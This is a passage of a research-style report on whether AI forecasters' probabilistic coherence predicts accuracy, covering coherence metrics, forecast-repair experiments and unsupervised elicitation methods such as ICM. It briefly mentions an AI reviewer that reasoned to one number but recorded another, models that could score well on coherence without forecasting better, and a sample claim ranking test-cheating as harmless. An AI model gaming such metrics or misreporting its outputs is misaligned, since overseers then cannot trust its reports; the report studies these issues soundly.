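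A plausible reason for the pattern is that a model that stays close to 50% when it is unsure will do well on Negation without knowing anything, whereas Cond requires it to multiply probabilities correctly across three separate sessions. Evidence from human forecasters also supports this explanation. Collins and colleagues report that coherence weighting worked better in the 2013 experiment when Karvetski and colleagues left out the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1. People who didn't know the answer often gave 50% to both, which made them look coherent.

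The arbitrage metric adds to the problem by penalizing violations more heavily near 0 and 1. Suppose one forecaster gives 97% to P and 8% to not-P, and another gives 50% and 55%. Both pairs add up to 105%, but the first forecaster's penalty is about 0.013 and the second's about 0.0025. If P happens, the first has a total Brier score of 0.007 and the second 0.55. The metric can therefore penalize a well-informed forecaster more than one who stays near 50% for the same size of error in the total, which may help explain the negative correlation for Negation on the news questions.

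### How coherent current models are

Incoherence was common in tests by Paleka and colleagues. The reasoning model o1-mini exceeded the arbitrage threshold on 58% of the Negation sets from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles. It did better on inequalities such as Consequence, with failure rates of 27% and 18%.

More recent models still often give incoherent probabilities when they answer related questions separately. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 scenarios built from *ForecastBench* questions. They checked whether the models gave equal probabilities to equivalent questions, gave exclusive and exhaustive outcomes probabilities that summed to 1, and gave more general events probabilities at least as high as more specific ones. In separate conversations, violation rates were above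 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma failed one scenario in 30.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation that keeps separate conversations consistent. Their test counts any violation, however small, as a failure, so a high failure rate doesn't mean the violations are large.

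*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) measured how far the probabilities given to a statement and its negation were from totaling 1, using 480 such pairs. The tasks were classification problems, such as whether one sentence contradicts another, rather than forecasts. Jev, a commercial model designed to return probabilities instead of text, missed the correct total by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated answers would produce. Jev also assigned too much probability to individual answers, giving three mutually exclusive labels an average total of 1.14, and averaging repeated answers would not remove this kind of error.

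The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B had an average coherence error of 0.122 when it wrote down its probabilities. The error rose to 0.293 when Li and colleagues instead calculated the probabilities from the model's preference for "yes" or "no" as its next word, as Yuan and colleagues do in training. With this method, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. A coherence score therefore depends on both the model and the method used to get its probabilities, and changing the method can affect the score more than changing the model.

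Confidence can also distort the comparison. When a model answers close to 0% or 100%, its two probabilities for a pair have little room to deviate from a total of 1, so it looks more coherent on this measure than a cautious model. To control for this, Li and colleagues compared pairs on which Jev and Qwen gave similar probabilities. Jev's answers were still more coherent than Qwen's next-word answers.

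FutureSearch reports that the best current agents, which research each question before answering, rarely fail logical checks outright, though it gives no failure rates. Research may help because an agent that finds the same evidence in two sessions is likely to reach similar answers. If FutureSearch is right, simple logical checks will do little to rank the best forecasters, since nearly all of them will pass.

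### Ranking agents by plausibility

FutureSearch measures whether an agent's forecasts are plausible together. A language model reviews the forecasts for tensions between them and revises any that don't seem to fit with the others. The score is how far it moves each forecast on average, in percentage points, so a low score means the forecasts needed little revision.

The company applied this to nine agents that had answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The rank correlation between the plausibility score and the Brier score was 0.85. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 was best on both measures, with 0.96 points moved per question, and the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 was worst on both, with 2.04.

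Much of this agreement comes from the top and bottom agents, which both measures rank first and last. With nine agents and no ties, a rank correlation of 0.85 means that the squared differences in rank add up to 18. All of that comes from the seven agents in between, so the correlation among them is only about 0.68. With so few agents, that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The accuracy ranking in the middle is also uncertain, because the Brier scores of the second to fifth agents are within 0.004 of each other.

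FutureSearch also points out that its score separates 26 of the 36 pairs of agents with statistical confidence, while Brier scores separate only 22. This shows that the score is precise, but a precise score may not measure forecasting skill. For example, the average length of an agent's answers might separate all 36 pairs without indicating which agent forecasts better.

Judging plausibility takes knowledge of the world, so an agent that shares the reviewer's knowledge will need fewer revisions. The score therefore partly measures agreement with the reviewer as a second forecaster. The score may be useful for ranking agents, but it is weak evidence that forecasters who obey the laws of probability are more accurate.

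FutureSearch builds forecasting agents, so it has an interest in the result. It also designed the review process and now uses the score in its own evaluations. It discloses that Opus 5's training cutoff, in May 2026, is close to the dates of the questions. An agent that remembered outcomes would look both accurate and consistent, but the company tested for this and found no sign of it.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

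The same problem arises with witnesses. Suppose a crime has ten suspects, and each witness has a 20% chance of naming the culprit and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If two independent witnesses name the same person, they have a 36% chance of being right. If a third also names that person, the chance rises to 56%. Agreement among poor witnesses can be fairly good evidence because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

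This works only if the witnesses are partly reliable and have not influenced each other. If each picks a suspect at random, two matching answers are right 10% of the time, the same as a single answer. If the second witness repeats the first, the chance that they are right stays at 20%.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), analyse witnesses who each assert a different statement. By "coherence" they mean how well the statements support one another, which is not the same as obeying the laws of probability. Let aᵢ be the probability, before anyone testifies, that exactly i of the n statements are false. Let x be the chance that a witness asserts a statement if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true. If the witnesses are independent and equally reliable, the probability that all the statements are true after the testimony is

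a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

When x = 1, a witness is as likely to assert a falsehood as a truth. The denominator is then the sum of all the prior probabilities, which is 1, so the answer is a₀, the same as before the testimony. Erik Olsson emphasizes in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement can strengthen credibility the witnesses already have individually but can't create it.

Bovens and Hartmann also proved that no measure of coherence based on the statements' prior probabilities can always identify which of two sets is more likely to be true, even when a₀ and the reliability of the witnesses are the same for both. For example, suppose two sets of three statements each have a 10% prior probability of being entirely true. The probabilities that one, two or three statements are false are 20%, 10% and 60% in set A, and 10%, 60% and 20% in set B. Set B ends up more probable if the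 witnesses are good (x = 0.1), at 86% against 82%, but set A does if they are poor (x = 0.5), at 33% against 31%. The order therefore depends on the witnesses' reliability, which can't be inferred from the statements. Olsson proved a similar result.

The same model produces all of a forecaster's answers to related questions, so a misconception in its training text can affect them all in the same way. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) give a similar warning about groups of people. If nineteen forecasters give the same number and a twentieth gives a very different one, the nineteen may be relying on the same information, and their consensus may reflect a shared bias.

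The coherence of the students' answers about the moon landing predicted their knowledge better when they could not easily adjust those answers to agree. Likewise, a language model's coherence across separate conversations should predict its accuracy better than its coherence within a single conversation, where it can more easily make its answers agree.

### Why the correlation may not survive training

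Training on a coherence reward also teaches the model to give answers that agree with each other. Asking the questions in separate sessions stops the model from comparing its answers at the time, but it doesn't remove the effect of training. A low penalty after training may therefore result from the training itself and no longer indicate knowledge.

Atanasov and Himmelstein note that the Good Judgment Project's website forced each person's probabilities for a question to sum to 100%. Everyone passed that check, so it could not help identify the better forecasters.

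A simple model shows how coherence and accuracy can be correlated across forecasters even if training improves coherence without improving accuracy. Suppose a forecaster's mistaken beliefs shift its probability for P by b and its probability for not-P by −b, so the shifts cancel when the two are added. Each answer also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of s. The average squared violation of the Negation rule is then 2s², which depends only on the noise, while the avoidable error per question is b² + s².

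Suppose a weak model has b = 0.2 and s = 0.1, and a strong model has b = 0.1 and s = 0.05. The weak model has an average squared violation of 0.02 and an avoidable error of 0.05, while the strong model has 0.005 and 0.0125. The more coherent model is also more accurate, because general ability reduces both kinds of error.

If training on coherence removes all the noise from the weak model but leaves its beliefs unchanged, its violation falls to zero, so it looks better than the strong model. However, its avoidable error falls only from 0.05 to 0.04, which is still more than three times the strong model's. This reduction of a fifth is real, but far smaller than the original comparison would suggest.

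Training could do better than this if the easiest way for a model to become coherent were to think more carefully about the events, since that might reduce b as well. It could do worse if the model became coherent by moving its forecasts toward 50%. Comparisons between existing forecasters can't distinguish these cases, because they don't show what happens when a forecaster becomes more coherent.

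## Experiments that repair incoherent forecasts

Researchers can test what coherence adds without training a forecaster. A program takes existing forecasts, replaces them with coherent ones by a fixed rule, and scores both versions on the same resolved questions. Because each question serves as its own control, this test can detect small gains that would be lost in a comparison between two forecasters.

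Moving a set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set is guaranteed to lower its total Brier score by at least the squared distance moved, provided the outcomes obey the assumed logical relations. The experiments show how large the gain is in practice and which questions receive it. They also suggest how much a coherence reward would help if it only taught a model to give the nearest coherent answers, without improving its reasoning about the events.

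### Human judges

In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001) collected undergraduates' probabilities for simple and compound weather events. No student's probabilities were coherent. A program then found the coherent probabilities closest to each student's answers, and these were reliably more accurate than the originals under a quadratic score.

*Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (Osherson and Vardi, 2006) extended the idea to panels. The method pools everyone's forecasts and finds the coherent list with the smallest total squared change from them. If the judges are all coherent and answer the same questions, the result is the ordinary average. The method is more useful when they answer different questions. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example. Alice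 gives 75% to P and 20% to Q. Bob gives 60% to P and 40% to "P and Q". Chris gives 0% to both Q and "P and Q". Each judge is coherent, but the averages are 10% for Q and 20% for "P and Q", which is impossible because "P and Q" can't be more likely than Q.

Solving the problem exactly takes too long for a large panel. Predd and colleagues instead repair the forecasts for small groups of events in turn, such as two events and their conjunction, and repeat the cycle until the forecasts converge. No cycle can worsen the total Brier score, however the events turn out. Their program processed a panel's forecasts on 1,598 different stock-market events in about ten seconds, while the earlier method took hours.

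They tested it on five collections of forecasts by business students, basketball fans and Houston homeowners. Each person judged 10 simple events and 24 compound ones. The table shows average Brier scores.

| Subject | Judges | Original | Each judge repaired alone | Plain average of judges | Panel repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
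| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each judge's forecasts separately lowered the scores by 9% to 19%. Repairing the whole panel's forecasts together lowered the scores further, but much of that reduction came from averaging. The joint repair improved on the plain average by 3% to 14%.

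These are large gains from a low starting point. The original forecasts on stocks and on housing scored worse than a constant 50%. The uninformed forecaster that treats every simple event as a fair coin would expect to score about 0.21, if the simple events were independent and happened half the time, and half the compound questions were of each kind. None of the five groups of individually repaired judges did appreciably better than that. So the repair may mostly have corrected for the judges' neglect of the logic of "and" and "or", without drawing out much of their knowledge of stocks or basketball.

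Predd and colleagues also report a measure that the dominance theorem does not cover, the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for events that didn't. Individual repair raised it in all five collections, including from 0.064 to 0.109 on stocks. But the fair-coin forecaster would score about 0.18 under the same assumptions, only because "or" questions come true more often than "and" questions.

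*Improving aggregated forecasts of probability* later extended the repair so that the analyst can add fixed constraints. Anchor questions would serve a similar purpose in training.

### Panels of language models

Some systems divide a problem among several language models, like a panel whose members each answer only some of the questions. Kotawala built such panels by randomly assigning each question in a set to one of four mid-sized models. He first repaired each model's own answers to the whole set, so any remaining incoherence came from combining models. The combined forecasts were incoherent in 33% of the "and" sets and 94% of the sets of mutually exclusive outcomes.

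Over 1,770 sets with known outcomes, projecting the combined forecasts onto the coherent set lowered the Brier score by 0.018 on average. Nearly all of the gain came from the least coherent sets. The score fell by 0.054 in the quarter furthest from coherence and did not measurably change in the closest half. This is expected from the projection bound, because a set of forecasts ten times closer to coherence has a hundredth of the guaranteed gain.

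Forecasts from stronger models need less repair. Kotawala repeated the test on mutually exclusive outcomes with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two other large models. The average distance from coherence fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98% of the sets were still incoherent, and projection still lowered the Brier score by 0.012. Disagreement between models explains only part of the incoherence. When Kotawala used four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of four different models, 22% to 60% of the distance remained, depending on the type of set.

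Kotawala also used a language model to reconcile the forecasts. Across 100 sets, the average distance from coherence fell from 0.214 to 0.028, but seven sets moved further away. Projection has an advantage in this comparison because it receives the logical relations as an explicit input, while the model has to infer them from the text.

The value of a repair also depends on how people use the forecasts. Kotawala simulated bettors who divided their money across outcomes in proportion to the forecasts. Repair raised the average logarithm of their payoff by 0.168. The gain was 0.006 for bettors whose strategy already made the forecasts coherent before betting.

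### ArbitrageForecaster

Users often want the answer to one question, not to a whole set. Paleka and colleagues designed a repair for this case called ArbitrageForecaster, a program wrapped around an ordinary forecaster. It relies on the arbitrage metric, which finds a coherent set of new prices as a by-product of calculating the penalty. To answer a question P, the program works as follows:

1. It asks the base forecaster for the probability of P.
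2. It takes the first check on its list, writes the related questions that the check requires, such as not-P, and asks the base forecaster about each one separately.
3. It calculates the coherent prices for the set and keeps the new price for P.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the next check, starting from the new price. The price of P now has more weight than the fresh answers, because it already combines several. Without this weighting, later checks would have too much influence.
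5. After the last check, it returns the price of P and discards the rest.

One pass may not make the program's answers coherent, even on the check it uses. Suppose the base forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When a user asks the original question, the program combines 0.5 with 0.6 and returns about 0.55. When a user asks the first paraphrase, the program paraphrases it again, combines 0.6 with 0.7, and returns about 0.65. The two answers still differ by about 0.1, as they did before the pass.

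The remedy is to apply the program to its own output. At depth 2, it combines 0.55 with 0.65 and returns about 0.60 for the original question. At depth r, it blends the base forecaster's answers to r + 1 successive wordings,

ℓᵣ = (1/2^r) Σᵢ C(r, i) aᵢ, for i from 0 to r,

where aᵢ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of the answer to the i-th wording, C(r, i) is the binomial coefficient, and ℓᵣ is the log-odds of the blended forecast. Neighbouring wordings share more and more of the same answers as r grows. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the forecasts converge to limits strictly between 0 and 1, the penalty on the check goes to zero. Negation should need less recursion, since the negation of not-P is nearly the same question as P, and both answers therefore draw on nearly the same pair.

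Applying all ten checks recursively takes 49 model calls per question at depth 1 and 49^r at depth r. Paleka and colleagues estimated that this would cost about 2 cents per question at depth 1 and $2,500 at depth 4, even with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, so they tested only Negation and Paraphrase, separately and together, at depths from 0 (no repair) to 4. They also tested ExpEvidence, which compares the forecast for P with forecasts for P given Q and given not-Q. Nesting that check would produce questions of the form "P given (Q given R)", which have no meaning in probability theory, so they applied it up to four times in a row with a new Q each time.

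The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions. Failures and penalties are after four rounds.

| Repair | Failure rate on the targeted check | Average penalty, all ten checks | Brier score after one round | Brier score after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
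| Negation and Paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

Every repair improved the check it targeted, but the effect on the other checks varied. Negation repair raised the average penalty on Cond from 0.062 to 0.131 and on And from 0.006 to 0.035. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or the untargeted checks, and they cite this as evidence that a model could score well on coherence without forecasting any better.

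The results of repair were mixed. Paraphrase and ExpEvidence repair each lowered the Brier score by about 0.01, and ExpEvidence repair also lowered the average penalty on all ten checks. Paleka and colleagues had expected ExpEvidence to help most, because it adjusts a forecast for a relevant consideration, but they don't regard the result as clear support for this. Both repairs may have helped simply because they average several answers about the same event, which reduces noise whatever the logical relation between the questions. Averaging the same number of repeated answers to the original question would test this. Paleka and colleagues suggest another control, in which the model thinks about the related questions before it answers.

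Negation repair also averages two estimates of P, the direct answer and 1 minus the answer to not-P, but it raised the mean squared error of the forecasts from 0.185 to 0.204. The squared error of a simple average is never more than the mean of the two squared errors, so the estimates taken from not-P must have scored at least 2 × 0.204 − 0.185 = 0.223. This bound is approximate because ArbitrageForecaster averages log-odds instead of probabilities. GPT-4o-mini was apparently worse at answering negated questions, and the repair carried those errors over to P.

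This doesn't contradict the dominance theorem. The repaired forecast for not-P would also score 0.204, so it would improve by at least as much as the forecast for P got worse. But ArbitrageForecaster discards the repaired forecast for not-P. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves that no repair made without using outcomes can guarantee a better score on one chosen question, because lowering a forecast worsens its score if the event happens and raising it worsens its score if the event doesn't.

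Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test with a much stronger model. They projected GPT-5.1's forecasts for each question and its related events onto the coherent set. The average squared violation on complementary pairs was 0.047, so the projection must improve the total score of an average set of questions by at least half that, about 0.023. But the reported Brier score fell by only 0.004, from 0.152 to 0.147. If that score covers only the original questions, as the Brier term in their training does, most of the guaranteed gain was on questions the researchers had generated for the repair.

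### Repairing implausible forecasts

One FutureSearch example gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. None of these methods would change those forecasts because they are already coherent, so the projection bound does not guarantee any gain. FutureSearch's repair would raise the 8% a little and lower the 7% a lot.

FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* describes a system that looks for drivers that several questions have in common, settles on one view of each driver, and revises the forecasts that don't fit. In an example from FutureSearch's *World Modeling*, a forecast of OpenAI's revenue and a forecast of when the company will go public may depend on the same assumptions, so both should use one version of them.

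FutureSearch tested the procedure on questions from its own benchmark, BTF-3. According to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future*, each question comes with a frozen collection of tens of thousands of web pages, and the agents cannot retrieve anything published after the forecast's simulated date. The reviewing model worked through the questions in date order, so later questions could not influence earlier forecasts.

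The repair improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, by 0.0003 to 0.0031. Four of the gains were statistically significant: 0.0031 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.0027 and 0.0017 for two agents built on GPT-5.5, and 0.0026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents whose forecasts needed more revision tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Claude Opus 5, which needed the least revision, had the smallest gain.

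A gain of 0.003 is about the difference between second and fourth place on FutureSearch's leaderboard. The repair costs a few dollars, while the agents' research costs a few thousand. The reviewer left most forecasts unchanged because their questions had no related questions to compare with. The forecasts it changed improved by 0.0048 on average, which, together with the overall gains, implies that it changed about a third of all forecasts.

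Nine improvements out of nine is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because the agents answered the same questions and the same procedure revised all their forecasts. FutureSearch also uses this benchmark to develop its forecaster, and warns that doing so can lead to overfitting. In eight cases the reviewer reasoned to one number but recorded another, and FutureSearch corrected these before scoring.

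### Separating logic from knowledge

FutureSearch's gains don't contradict ArbitrageForecaster's failure, because the two repairs use different information. ArbitrageForecaster's calculation uses only the base model's probabilities and the logical relation between the questions. When those probabilities are 8% and 7%, the calculation can't take into account that Austria is an unlikely target. FutureSearch's reviewer is a language model trained on a great deal of text about Europe. It can make forecasts consistent with each other, apply evidence from one question to another, or correct a forecast using information from its training. Any of these could have produced the gains.

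The projection bound gives a rough way to tell them apart. When a repair enforces rules that are equations, and no forecast hits the limit at 0 or 1, the expected gain equals the average squared movement of the forecasts. The reviewer moved Claude Sonnet 5's forecasts by 2.04 percentage points on average. If it moved a third of them by about 6 points each and left the rest unchanged, the average squared movement would be about 0.0012, less than half of the measured gain of 0.0031. That suggests the reviewer had some information about which way to move them. But a few very large revisions could raise the average squared movement enough to match the measured gain. FutureSearch has published every revision for five of the nine agents, so anyone can do the exact calculation for those.

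If FutureSearch is right that current agents rarely fail logical checks, purely logical repair could guarantee very little of the gain.

FutureSearch interprets the larger gains for less consistent agents as a sign that those agents had more inconsistency to remove. But the gains could also come from the reviewer's knowledge, because a reviewer that knew more than an agent would revise and improve that agent's forecasts more, even if it looked at each forecast in isolation.

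To test that possibility, the same reviewer could revise each forecast on its own, with the agent's reasoning and the same amount of compute but without any related forecasts. Any gain in this control would come from a second opinion, and only the full procedure's additional gain would come from comparing related questions. Another version could show the reviewer the evidence gathered for related questions but not the probabilities, to separate the effect of borrowed evidence from that of consistency. Projecting the same forecasts onto the set of coherent probabilities would measure how much of the gain comes from logic alone.

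In the nearest existing comparison, Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts. Because the same model made and reviewed the forecasts, it had little outside knowledge to add. The revised forecasts satisfied all the logical rules to within numerical precision, but their Brier score was 0.158, 4% worse than the original. Exact projection of the same forecasts had improved the score by 3%. Both repairs removed the whole incoherence penalty, so a coherence reward would rate them equally despite their opposite effects on accuracy.

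## Experiments that train models to agree with themselves

Repairing forecasts changes a model's answers but not the model. Questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, are the easiest way to test whether training for agreement makes the model itself more accurate. Researchers can hide the answers during training, reward the model for some form of agreement between its responses, and then grade it against the hidden answers.

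In most of these experiments, the model gives a single answer or a yes or no rather than a probability, so the rewards are closer to self-agreement than to coherence. Several experiments have produced large gains in accuracy without labels (correct answers supplied for training). Much of the later research investigates where those gains come from.

### A probe for truth

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues developed an early method of this kind, which reads a model's beliefs from its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. For each claim, the researcher writes one copy that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and records the activations at the last word. The researcher then subtracts each group's average,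 which removes most of the difference between the two words themselves. A probe, a weighted sum of the activations, then turns each copy into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the two numbers for each claim add up to 1 and one is close to 0.

The second requirement, a loss term that penalizes indecision, keeps the probe from answering 50% to everything. On ten datasets, the probe did better than asking the model directly. Swapping true and false leaves the loss unchanged, so researchers usually check both directions against the labels and report the better one.

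The loss term that penalizes indecision does not rule out other wrong solutions. For 100 claims, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to call one copy of each claim true and the other false, and all of them have zero loss. A weighted sum of activations can produce only a tiny fraction of these, but it can pick up any property that the model represents strongly and that switches between the two copies. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that when the prompt described a character's opinions, the probe could learn to detect whether an answer agreed with the character instead of whether it was true.

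Canavan and colleagues found the same weakness in a wider range of methods. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points and a different verb tense by less than 2, perhaps because the model represents these properties less strongly. In another test, the prompts asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

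Hess and Levine suggest training probes on larger sets of related events, so that the probes' outputs must also satisfy the rules for "and" and "or". This would rule out some of the properties a probe might track, but not the opinions of a character whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

### Training answers and checks to match

A year later, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to a model's written answers in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They noticed that ChatGPT could answer "15" when asked for 7 + 8 and then respond "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They compared the answers a model produces as a generator with its judgments of those answers as a validator. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and the open model Alpaca-30B 60%.

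A validator that approves everything would be perfectly consistent. To keep the validator from doing this, Li and colleagues sometimes asked the generator for a deliberately wrong answer, which the validator had to reject. In other tasks, the validator chose between two options in random order. The researchers kept only the consistent pairs of responses, trained the model to reproduce them, and repeated the process with the new model.

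This can improve accuracy because a correct answer is more likely to pass the check. Before training, Alpaca-30B's generator was right on 67% of the arithmetic questions and its validator on 74%. If their mistakes were independent, the share of correct answers among the consistent ones would be

(0.67 × 0.74) / (0.67 × 0.74 + 0.33 × 0.26) ≈ 85%.

If the validator instead approved every mistake the generator made, the share would stay at 67%. Li and colleagues found that consistent arithmetic responses were 17% more accurate than unfiltered ones, so the validator's mistakes were at least partly independent of the generator's.

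Over three rounds of training, Alpaca-30B's average consistency on six tasks rose from 65% to 94%. The starting point was slightly higher than before because two tasks now allowed step-by-step reasoning. Training on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, did not raise consistency. The generator's average score rose from 64% to 76% in the first round but fell to 74% by the third, although consistency had risen another 8 points. On one task, which asked the model to change a number in an equation to reach a new total, the generator's score rose from 44% to 63%, then fell to 48%.

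The gains also varied by task. On trivia questions and on rewriting text in a given style, the validator improved but the generator did no better than after unfiltered training. Li and colleagues explain that when one role is much stronger, the consistent pairs mostly reflect that role, so only the weaker one can learn from them. With the smaller Alpaca-7B, consistency on the style task rose from 61% to 82% while the generator's score fell slightly.

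### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result of this kind. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model and unlabelled items, such as claims that may be true or false. It searches for the set of labels in which each label is easiest for the model to predict from all the others.

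For each item, the method puts the other items and their labels into the model's prompt and records the probability that the model gives to the item's own label. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the mutual predictability of the set. The full score is

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α is usually 50 at the start.

The second term is there because giving every item the same label would maximize mutual predictability. If every label in the prompt is "True", the model will confidently predict "True" for the next item. Wen and colleagues prevent this with simple logical rules. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem cannot both be correct, and response A cannot be better than response B if B is also better than A.

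One of their examples has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The rules require opposite labels within each pair, but they still permit a labelling in which honesty and correct code are the harmful choices. The ordinary labelling is more predictable to the model because of what it learned about harm in pretraining. A coherence penalty on forecasts has no comparable way to distinguish true answers from their opposites.

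Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. It picks another item and adds the label that the model considers most likely given the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks from 10 to 0.01 during the search.

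Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from poor starting points. The search can also return to labeled items and correct their labels. It takes two to four steps per item on average. The researcher then trains the model on the finished labels or puts them in its prompt as examples.

The table shows accuracy on three tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics and the 70B version for the others.

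| Task | Asking the model directly | Burns probe | ICM | Training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | about 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | about 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | about 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The labels in the last column are the benchmarks' own answers for the first two tasks and crowdworkers' judgments for the third. Wen and colleagues thought the results looked too good to be true, so they reran the method on files with the labels removed. One member of the team also reproduced the findings with a different model and separate code.

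In a fourth task, the model decided which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. ICM reached 79.7% accuracy, almost the same as training on the correct answers, so the method can bring out patterns people cannot easily see.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about the same as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. In an earlier version that Anthropic described in 2025, a separate preference model favoured the assistant trained without human labels. But the human labels did contain information that ICM could not supply, since the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 of them reached 66% on two hard test sets where most reward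 models were close to chance.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) applied the approach to human values in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. Its average performance across six models and four datasets matched that of training examples with correct labels.

### What the search adds

Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of ICM's success. The logical rules, the part of ICM closest to this report's subject, contribute less to its accuracy, and removing them made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. The rules prevent collapse, since without them the search almost always gave every item the same label on the task of comparing responses.

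Some of the gain may not need the search either. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026). Giving the model examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking it directly and giving it many correctly labeled examples. Random labels don't indicate which claims are true, but they show a pretrained model what kind of task it faces. The low scores from direct questions therefore understate what the models could already do.

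The search does add something beyond that. Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models trained on these labels did worse than models trained on ICM's, probably because ICM's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task, while random mistakes make the task harder to learn.

ICM fails when the model would not think of the desired concept on its own. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Making the labels agree with each other could not reveal the preference, because it was arbitrary and appeared in neither the instruction nor the pretraining text.

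### Coherence as the probability of a whole set

Qiu and colleagues explain these successes with their own measure of coherence, the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers. Unlike a coherence penalty, this measure depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so two models pretrained on different text could rank the same two sets of answers in opposite orders.

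Mutual predictability is closely related to this measure, but it predicts each answer from all the others, while the probability of the set predicts each answer only from the earlier ones. Suppose a model gives a chance of one in a trillion to the answer "yes" on all 100 questions of a test, and otherwise gives each correct answer an independent 80% chance, with half of the correct answers being "yes". Given 99 answers of "yes", the model will predict "yes" for the hundredth with near certainty, so the all-yes set has nearly perfect mutual predictability. But its probability corresponds to about 40 bits, compared with 32 bits for the correct answers, so the correct answers score better on Qiu and colleagues' measure. This helps explain why ICM needs rules against uniform labels.

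Their bound on the gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on N labelled questions leads to a guarantee for a learner that uses those labels. The learner chooses the set of answers with the best accuracy on those questions after subtracting a penalty for long descriptions. If the model needs D bits to describe the correct answers to all the questions, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's overall accuracy is at least

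1 − √[(4D + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N].

With 10,000 labels and δ = 5%, the guarantee is 80% if the correct answers take 100 bits, but only 37% if they take 1,000. A better pretrained model needs fewer bits, so its guarantee is stronger. A further theorem makes this precise: a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the model's distribution over answers is as close as possible to the one that generated the correct answers.

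The second theorem applies only to extremely unlucky outcomes, where log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the number of bits in the description. Qiu and colleagues point out that a method with the best worst-case bound can still perform worse than others in typical cases, and they did not compare methods in those cases. The theory also assumes that the order of examples doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of language models. For training without labels, Qiu and colleagues only conjecture, with an informal argument, that maximizing coherence alone can achieve the same thing.

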